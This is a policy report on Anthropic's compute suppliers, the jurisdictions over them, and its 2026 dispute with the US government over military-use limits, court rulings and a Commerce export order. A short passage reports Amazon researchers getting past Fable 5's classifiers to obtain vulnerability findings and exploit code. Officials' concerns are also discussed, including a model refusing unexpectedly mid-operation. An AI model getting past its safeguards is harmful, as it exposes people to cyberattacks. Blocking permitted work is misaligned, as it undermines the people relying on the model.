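# AI compute and jurisdiction when a developer's home government opposes its safety policies

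## What safety commitments need from compute, and who controls it

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish safety commitments, which are rules for themselves about which uses they will refuse, what tests a model must pass before customers can have it, and how they will guard it against theft. To keep these commitments, a developer needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, and a say over how its models run on those machines. Many developers rent most of their compute from other companies. Governments have authority over both the developers and the companies they rent from. The developer's home government, in the country where it has its legal seat and headquarters, usually has the most influence.

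Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is one developer whose home government has opposed a safety commitment. The essay *AI, at a Crossroads* recounts how its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give the US Defense Department unlimited rights to use Claude for autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and Pentagon contractors had to stop using Claude. Officials had their own interest at stake, since a supplier that can restrict a model can also restrict an army that relies on it. Most of the data centres that Anthropic is publicly known to rent are in the United States. Whether the company can keep refusing depends partly on what it needs from those data centres to uphold its refusal, and on who else has some control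 over them.

### Five kinds of commitment

A developer can enforce a limit on use, such as the one on mass surveillance, because customers reach the model through servers that run the developer's software. There the developer can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. Filtering takes some extra computing, but enforcement depends far more on the developer, or a cloud company under contract to it, running the model. Anyone who has the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. The only limit left is then the refusals trained into the weights, and further training can remove most of those.

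Conditions for release are promises to hold a model back until it passes set tests. Testing uses compute, but waiting costs more, because the developer keeps paying for chips it rented to sell the model. Anthropic's position became public in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's compute contracts bind it while its customers can leave at any time. A government that drives away some of those customers makes each week of delay harder to afford, even if it never mentions the release rule.

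A developer that commits to weight security promises to protect its model's weights from thieves, including foreign intelligence services. Every data centre that runs the model must hold a working copy of the weights in its chips' memory. A developer that serves customers from a dozen sites must therefore trust the guards, technicians and network links at all of them, and many of those staff work for another company. Adding sites abroad makes the developer less dependent on any one government but gives it more sites to secure.

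To be ready to pause training, a developer needs money more than chips, because it must be able to pay for chips that sit idle. Under its largest cloud contracts, Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. The company's best-known promise to pause was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models become. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, that promise was only ever implicit, and from the first day the policy also had a clause letting Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The essay adds that each time Anthropic loosened the policy, its valuation was higher, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other, since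 the valuation was rising throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds no willingness in the filing to slow down alone, only to do so if the whole industry did.

On Mowshowitz's reading, access for outside testers is the only part of that programme that Anthropic will carry out by itself, by having evaluators work inside the company. Testers need time on the chips that run the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, but they need far less than customers use. Permission is the weak point, because a government that decides who may handle a model can keep testers out even when the developer has free chips and wants the test done.

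### The layers of control

A developer depends on other companies to carry out its decisions about compute. The developer holds the weights, writes the software and signs the contracts, but a cloud operator runs the machines and can suspend an account in minutes. A different firm often owns the building, and others supply the chips and electricity. Each of these companies is subject to some state's authority.

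One of Anthropic's own projects shows how far apart these parties can be. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company announced $50 billion of data centres with the British firm Fluidstack, in several US locations including Texas and New York. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two financing chains for the project, one for the chips and one for the buildings.

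Anthropic leases more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI processors that Google designs, for five years from a company that exists only for this transaction. That company owns the TPU racks, which it bought with up to $34.5 billion of debt from investors led by funds managed by Apollo, an asset manager. The chipmaker Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

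The buildings are at five sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site, a project company owns the data centre, Fluidstack rents it, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Google protects the lenders if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, the site developed by TeraWulf, Google can pay the missed rent and take over Fluidstack's lease.

Epoch AI asks whether investors will fund AI at this scale and concludes that they will. For safety commitments, the default clauses matter more, because they give the machines to one of Anthropic's suppliers or a buyer if Anthropic cannot pay. A government that damaged Anthropic's revenue badly enough would trigger these clauses without issuing any order about chips.

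The layers also differ in how quickly a refusal takes effect. A data centre that loses electricity stops at once, or when its backup runs out. A chip supplier has little control over processors it has already delivered, but it decides who gets the next generation, and a developer that misses a generation falls behind its rivals within a year or two. The developer has few alternatives, because a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all of the computing power behind AI models (Stanford HAI, 2026).

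Anthropic has tried to reduce the cloud operators' control over its compute. It has written software that shifts work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips at different clouds. This took years of investment, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The software helps in a dispute with one operator, but very little against an authority that all the operators obey.

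### Four grounds for a state's authority

States claim authority over compute on four grounds: territory, nationality, the origin of the technology, and persons.

The simplest form of control over compute is territorial. A state can send officers into a data centre on its soil, cut the electricity or remove the machines without anyone's cooperation. When a developer rents compute abroad, the host government, meaning that of the country where the data centre is located, has this control.

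US courts can order Anthropic to act on anything it controls, including servers in other countries, because it is a US company. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its address. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit. This changes what directors owe to shareholders but does not exempt the company from government orders.

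The United States claims jurisdiction over many advanced chips wherever they go, on the grounds that American firms designed them or that they were made partly with American tools. Other governments dispute jurisdiction based on a technology's origin more than jurisdiction based on territory or nationality. The US controls still work because buyers who ignore them risk losing their next shipment.

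A state's authority over persons covers its citizens, its residents and anyone else it can physically reach. If an engineer in San Francisco holds the passwords to a server in Europe, US authorities can give the engineer an order about that server.

A single site can fall under all four. The data centre described below is in Norway, and Volta, the cloud company that supplies it, is based in Singapore. The customer is American, the chips are Nvidia's, and some of the people with access to the model presumably work in California. Norway can shut the site, while the United States cannot enter it but can claim jurisdiction through the customer, the chips and the staff.

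### Where the world's AI compute stands

On the available figures, the United States leads by a wide margin in both territory and nationality. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which maps 482 existing clusters from Epoch AI's data, puts 77.6 per cent of their total performance in the United States, 10.8 per cent in China and 11.6 per cent in all other countries. These figures need some caution because the page is anonymous and undated. It also omits clusters whose location or performance is unknown, including those their owners do not disclose, so it may well understate China's share.

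Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies run data centres on several continents, so some of the compute outside the United States also belongs to firms under US authority. A developer looking for compute beyond the reach of both Washington and Beijing would therefore have only a fraction of that 11.6 per cent to choose from.

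Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI, so a developer that rents compute could bid for some of the rest. But nearly all the good chips come from companies under US law or from their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Anthropic's compute portfolio

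Anthropic's S-1 and its amendments, including *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, give an unusually full record of what one developer has promised to pay for compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an amendment of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of compute commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put the figure eight days later at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September.

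The table covers six suppliers. The financial and exit terms for the three big clouds come from the 2 November amendment, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Amazon's capacity comes from Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), and Google's from Anthropic's own announcement. The SpaceX entry comes from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares the two companies' filings. The Nscale entry draws on Capelouto (2026), *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*, and ITPro's *Reports*. The entry for the Norwegian site draws on The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*.

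| Supplier | Capacity | Cost | Period | Location | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | No sites named in the reported terms | Anthropic, if Amazon commits a material breach and does not cure it |
| Google (TPUs with Broadcom) | 5 GW, starting in 2027 | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | No sites named in the reported terms | No exit reported; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
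| Microsoft | No figure in the reported terms | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | No sites named in the reported terms | Anthropic, for Microsoft's breach or for any block not delivered |
| SpaceX | About 325,000 Nvidia chips in June 2026 | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | Tennessee | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | 460 MW | $45bn | Six years, from late 2027 | Mason County, West Virginia | No exit reported; depends on Nscale's financing |
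| Volta | 133 MW | $10bn | Six years, handover complete by March 2027 | Tydal, Norway | No exit reported |

Google's row combines figures from two documents that may not cover exactly the same thing. The $121.3 billion is for a hosting contract of March 2026, while the five gigawatts come from an agreement that Anthropic announced with Google and Broadcom in April. Sean lists another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations.

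A clause against cancellation in a cloud contract binds only the two companies that signed it. If a government lawfully forbade Amazon to serve Anthropic, Amazon would stop, and it would probably have a good defence against a claim for breach. Without such an order, Anthropic's three cloud contracts look safe, because Anthropic has few ways out and the cloud companies have strong commercial reasons to keep collecting payment.

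Besides renting computing capacity to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. They cannot outvote Anthropic, so their leverage over its safety rules comes from the supply of chips. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and their stakes are capped at 12 and 14.99 per cent respectively, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). After the share sale, a single founders' share will carry 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters.

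SpaceX is Anthropic's least secure compute supplier. Anthropic first took the Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026. By June the price was $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at Colossus II, and after three months either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX wanted the short term. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that it "might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Under the terms in the October S-1, the price rises to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December. Those terms are also a little firmer, allowing no notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. SpaceX could therefore leave the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

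Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year at the full rate. The minimums it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft average roughly $34 billion a year combined. Anthropic already relies on short-term capacity for some of its operations. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount from one unnamed customer that quarter, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. Short-term capacity costs more per chip, so it provided less than half of the computing.

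SpaceX has also told US regulators that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. A government that wanted to pressure Anthropic would then need no legal power over the chips, only a supplier willing to end the contract by letter, and that supplier would lose little by doing so. This is an inference from the contract terms, which make this the easiest route in Anthropic's compute portfolio.

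Nscale is a London company, as TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* notes, but its Monarch campus is in West Virginia. Britain has jurisdiction over the operator, while the United States has jurisdiction over the land, the customer and the chips, so using a British operator gives Anthropic little protection from the US government. Nscale (2026) plans to generate power on the site, which is less common and would reduce its dependence on an outside utility. According to Schulz, in *Mason County Data Center Reportedly Nets Muli-Billion Dollar Client*, Anthropic has taken about a third of the planned 1.3 gigawatts. Microsoft had earlier signed a letter of intent for all of it, but that deal reportedly fell through.

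Of the six, only Volta's site is known to be outside the United States. Volta announced a contract with an unnamed AI laboratory, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Verdict. The bitcoin-mining company Bitdeer runs the site on hydropower.

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Peterson (2026), an analyst at the investment research firm 22V, estimated from the deals that Anthropic had 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 and would have more than 30 by the end of the decade. The SpaceX chips are already running, and Anthropic expected well over a gigawatt of Google capacity to start up during 2026. Anthropic (2026) says the larger agreement with Google and Broadcom will deliver capacity only from 2027. Nscale's first building should open at the end of that year.

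Cape Fear Advisors report from the amended filing that about $213.8 billion of the commitments can still fall through, because a party may terminate or a supplier has yet to secure financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Nearly all of that money is due after September 2027, months after SpaceX could leave. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it has spread its compute over so many providers. That spread helps with delays and bankruptcies, but it helps less when the home government is the source of the trouble, since four of the six suppliers are American and a fifth is building on American soil. The Norwegian site, when complete, will equal about 7 per cent of the capacity that Peterson thinks Anthropic had at the start of 2026, and less than half a per cent of what it is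 contracting for by 2030.

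## Procurement blacklisting and compulsion orders

The US government's first measures against Anthropic grew out of a contract negotiation. Most of them concerned the government's own purchases, but one, read literally, would have cut the company off from its chips and cloud servers.

### From contract talks to a ban

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote it after both sides had submitted their evidence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company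 a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department obtains AI. OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, all three had already lifted their ordinary guardrails for unclassified military work, and an official claimed that one had accepted the new standard in full.

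Amodei supported the limit on weapons that select and attack targets without a human because he thought Claude was too unreliable for them, given the harm a mistake would cause. He supported the limit on surveillance because he worried that AI can assemble information about Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

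Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

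Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reported that within hours OpenAI had signed the deal Anthropic had turned down.

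The formal justification came later, in a four-page risk assessment that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, finished on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth mixed their argument with insults, but it still deserves an answer. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. A company that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own judgement for that of elected officials and the courts, and voters cannot remove its directors. If the surveillance laws are out of date, Congress can amend them. A supplier with worse values than Anthropic's could claim the same right to set conditions on the army.

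A senior official also raised a practical objection, telling Axios that both limits had a large grey area around them and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case with a vendor or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking an operation. Michael said in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time when it wanted an exception. Unexpected blocking had a small precedent in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

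The department's third concern was trust. After US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, an Anthropic executive asked the software firm Palantir whether Claude had been involved, according to the official. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with its partners beyond routine technical matters, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he did not object to this use of Claude. In his risk assessment, Michael warned that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic could disable or alter during a war. By the summer the government had narrowed this concern to future versions of Claude, in which Anthropic might hide guardrails that enforced its own views.

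A supply-chain designation can exclude Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military, which cancelling a contract would not have done. The Pentagon also depended on Claude, the first model on its classified networks, and an official conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, defended the designation because of this dependence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a "mission-critical" vendor reserving control over lawful military uses.

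The harder it is for a customer to go elsewhere, the more a supplier's refusal amounts to a veto. The Pentagon could not switch quickly in February 2026, which gives the argument some force. Still, it had accepted the same two limits for years, and Anthropic was offering to help it switch. Democratic control is a good reason for the department to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and nobody in the case disputed that it could. It is a much weaker reason to stop others from dealing with the supplier it rejected.

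### Two supply-chain laws

Hegseth used two laws meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government computer systems. According to Lawfare, a national security law website, the older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, followed a breach in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. It lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. The Secretary can do this only if there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. He must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

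Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows the head of any executive agency to exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases of information technology, including ordinary office systems. Its definition of risk covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, while the older law refers to an adversary. That wording suits a case against an American company better than the older law's does, although the definition also includes sabotage and malice.

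Challenges under the two laws go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 provides no such route and restricts judicial review when the government keeps its reasons secret. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around that restriction. On 9 March, Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the section 4713 designation and sued in San Francisco over both the section 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February.

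The table sets out the four measures, based on Judge Lin's order and the case record in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Measure | Whom it restricted | Legal basis | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency, from using Anthropic's technology | The post cited no statute | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's announced ban, 27 February | Every military contractor, from any commercial activity with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded | Judge Lin blocked it |
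| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic, from work on the department's national security systems | Title 10 | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Anthropic, from the department's technology purchases, including as a subcontractor | Title 41 | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The formal designation under section 3252 was far narrower than Hegseth's post. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the court military contractors could go on using Claude for their commercial customers and for other federal agencies. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. Contractors had little reason to rely on these limits in early March, when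 the Department of War's chief information officer had just ordered Claude off all its systems within 180 days and told staff to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

### How the announced ban would have reached compute

Nvidia sells to the US military and also supplies chips that Anthropic needs to survive. Axios pointed out within days that Hegseth's words, taken at face value, would have ended its sales to Anthropic. A literal ban would also have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon, to choose between hosting Claude and working for the military, and it would have covered their investments in Anthropic. The Pentagon would have gained power over Anthropic's entire supply of computing without issuing any order about it.

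The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to issue the ban. But the Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires, so Judge Lin reasoned that it could have enforced the ban by quietly passing over contractors that ignored it. In March, the government's lawyer refused to accept an injunction against this part of the announcement and said that the department "will take action as needed". By then, several law firms had warned clients that military contractors might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

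No supplier of chips or cloud capacity is known to have withdrawn. Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which is also a military contractor, all took on large compute contracts with Anthropic between March and May 2026, and four technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington. This is weaker evidence that Anthropic's compute supply was safe than it looks. Judge Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, so suppliers had to decide without a court's protection for only four weeks. The Pentagon also had reason to hesitate, because strict enforcement would have cut it off from Nvidia and its main cloud providers. A smaller host that relied on military work and had less to offer the Pentagon might have withdrawn.

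### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before those of other customers. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, terms broad enough to cover data centre capacity. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court has ruled on how it applies to an AI model.

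The government could most easily defend an order to keep supplying the Claude Gov model that the military already had. An order to supply that model without the two restrictions would be more contentious. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that the exception protects prices and payment, and that a supplier cannot use its own terms to avoid a defence order.

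Removing the two restrictions on Claude Gov would take almost no technical work, because they exist only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic had already given up the control that a developer normally has through its servers, so the restrictions depended on the Pentagon following the contract.

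If Claude Gov itself refused a task because of its training, the government would need a different model, and Anthropic would have to train one. The same Commerce rules let a company decline an order for an item it does not supply. But Anthropic already builds a special model for the government, and officials could present further retraining as a variation on it. The company would probably also argue that an order to write code and shape a model's answers is compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI used another law to obtain an order requiring Apple to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, and the courts never settled the question.

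Compulsion would also have done little to address the fear behind the blacklisting. Officials said they worried that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model, but an order to retrain would have put its unwilling engineers in charge of that work. Judge Lin considered the two threats inconsistent, because the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. The threats are less contradictory than she suggested, since a customer's heavy dependence on a supplier can be a reason to distrust it. But officials who really expected sabotage would hardly have wanted to force more of Anthropic's product into their own systems.

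### The rulings

Judge Lin's final ruling of 27 August went against the government on nearly every point. She held that Section 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government had dropped its claim that the company could switch off a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI system. That left only its distrust of Anthropic, which it based on the company's public criticism and questions about how the military used Claude. The department had also broken its own rules by taking the risk assessment from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

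The judge also found that the measures punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Before the dispute became public, no document in the record raised a supply-chain concern about Anthropic. Michael's assessment then listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Axios reported in early March that defence officials were angry about Amodei's public statement and felt he should have walked away more quietly, which gives some support to the judge's view.

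Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. Under her ruling, the department can still use ordinary means to stop buying Claude. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

Anthropic did worse in the D.C. Circuit, which handled the section 4713 designation. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

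Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job and that Hegseth had stayed within the statute and the Constitution. The majority thought it reasonable to designate Anthropic after its refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A model could refuse in the middle of an operation because of its training, so this danger would remain even if, as Judge Lin found, Anthropic cannot reach deployed models. It also applies to some degree to every model with trained refusals, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

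Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She read words such as "sabotage" as requiring a bad actor, and at the hearing in May she said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of maliciousness, Law & Crime reported. The majority's broader reading matters to any developer with a safety commitment, because an openly stated limit on use can be enough for exclusion.

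The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, but they also reached opposite conclusions, on largely the same events, about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind the courts in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. For now, the Defense Department may exclude Claude from its own purchases, but other agencies may buy it, and military contractors may do business with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work.

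### What the blacklisting cost, and whether the limits held

The cancelled Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic's compute commitments for the twelve months from October 2026 total $70.7 billion, so the direct loss would not have affected its ability to pay for compute.

Losses among other customers could have been far larger. In March, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic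 made these forecasts for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Judge Lin replied that her injunction was in force by then.

Even the narrow designation discourages business that it does not forbid. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor with a small Claude subscription and a large Pentagon contract, that may be cheaper than proving that it never uses Claude on the contract. Contractors that drop Claude for this reason can reproduce part of Hegseth's ban without any order. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may also make contractors more careful about airing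 disputes with the department.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors in its S-1 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Anthropic also warned that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection. Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every plausible danger, so the warnings show what Anthropic thinks could happen but give little evidence of how likely it is. The dispute had not deterred investors before the filing, and suppliers kept signing long contracts. The government had also used an export order against Anthropic's models in June, before the filing, which makes it harder to tell how much of any lost business the blacklisting caused.

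Anthropic gave up other restrictions during the talks but kept its two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, even when the alternative was losing the whole federal government as a customer. Its importance to the government probably helped it keep them. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model for defensive cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

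The limits' effect outside Anthropic is less clear. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic can decide what it sells Claude for, but if the Pentagon changed its plans, it could use a capable model from another developer that had accepted its terms.

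### The scaling policy change of February 2026

Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum. The record of the negotiations contains little evidence that the company did so to placate the government. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on use, whereas the scaling policy is about safeguards. In Judge Lin's account of the emails between Amodei and Michael from early December to early March, the two men argue over permitted uses and exchange contract language. Neither that account nor her description of the ultimatum mentions a demand to change the scaling policy. Weakening it would have been an odd concession, since the Pentagon had not asked for it and Anthropic publicly rejected the actual demand in the same month.

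Competition explains the change better than the dispute does. By October 2024, a year before the talks about GenAI.mil began, the policy let Anthropic loosen its commitments if other developers did not match them, and the company had already weakened some thresholds. Its S-1 also supports this explanation, if Mowshowitz is right that the company offers there to slow down only together with the rest of the industry. The dispute may still have had an indirect effect, because a company that expects to lose government customers will find it harder to hold back a model while its rivals release theirs. The only evidence for this effect is the coincidence of dates, which is weak evidence.

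## Export orders aimed at the model itself

The Pentagon's designations restricted who could buy Claude for military work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models for any purpose. The order did not restrict the company's chips, cloud contracts or data centres, but within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for all its customers.

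### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

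Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

There are conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An official gave a similar account, adding that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval.

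At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately imposes a licence requirement on one company for a named item, with immediate effect. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but gave no facts to support it.

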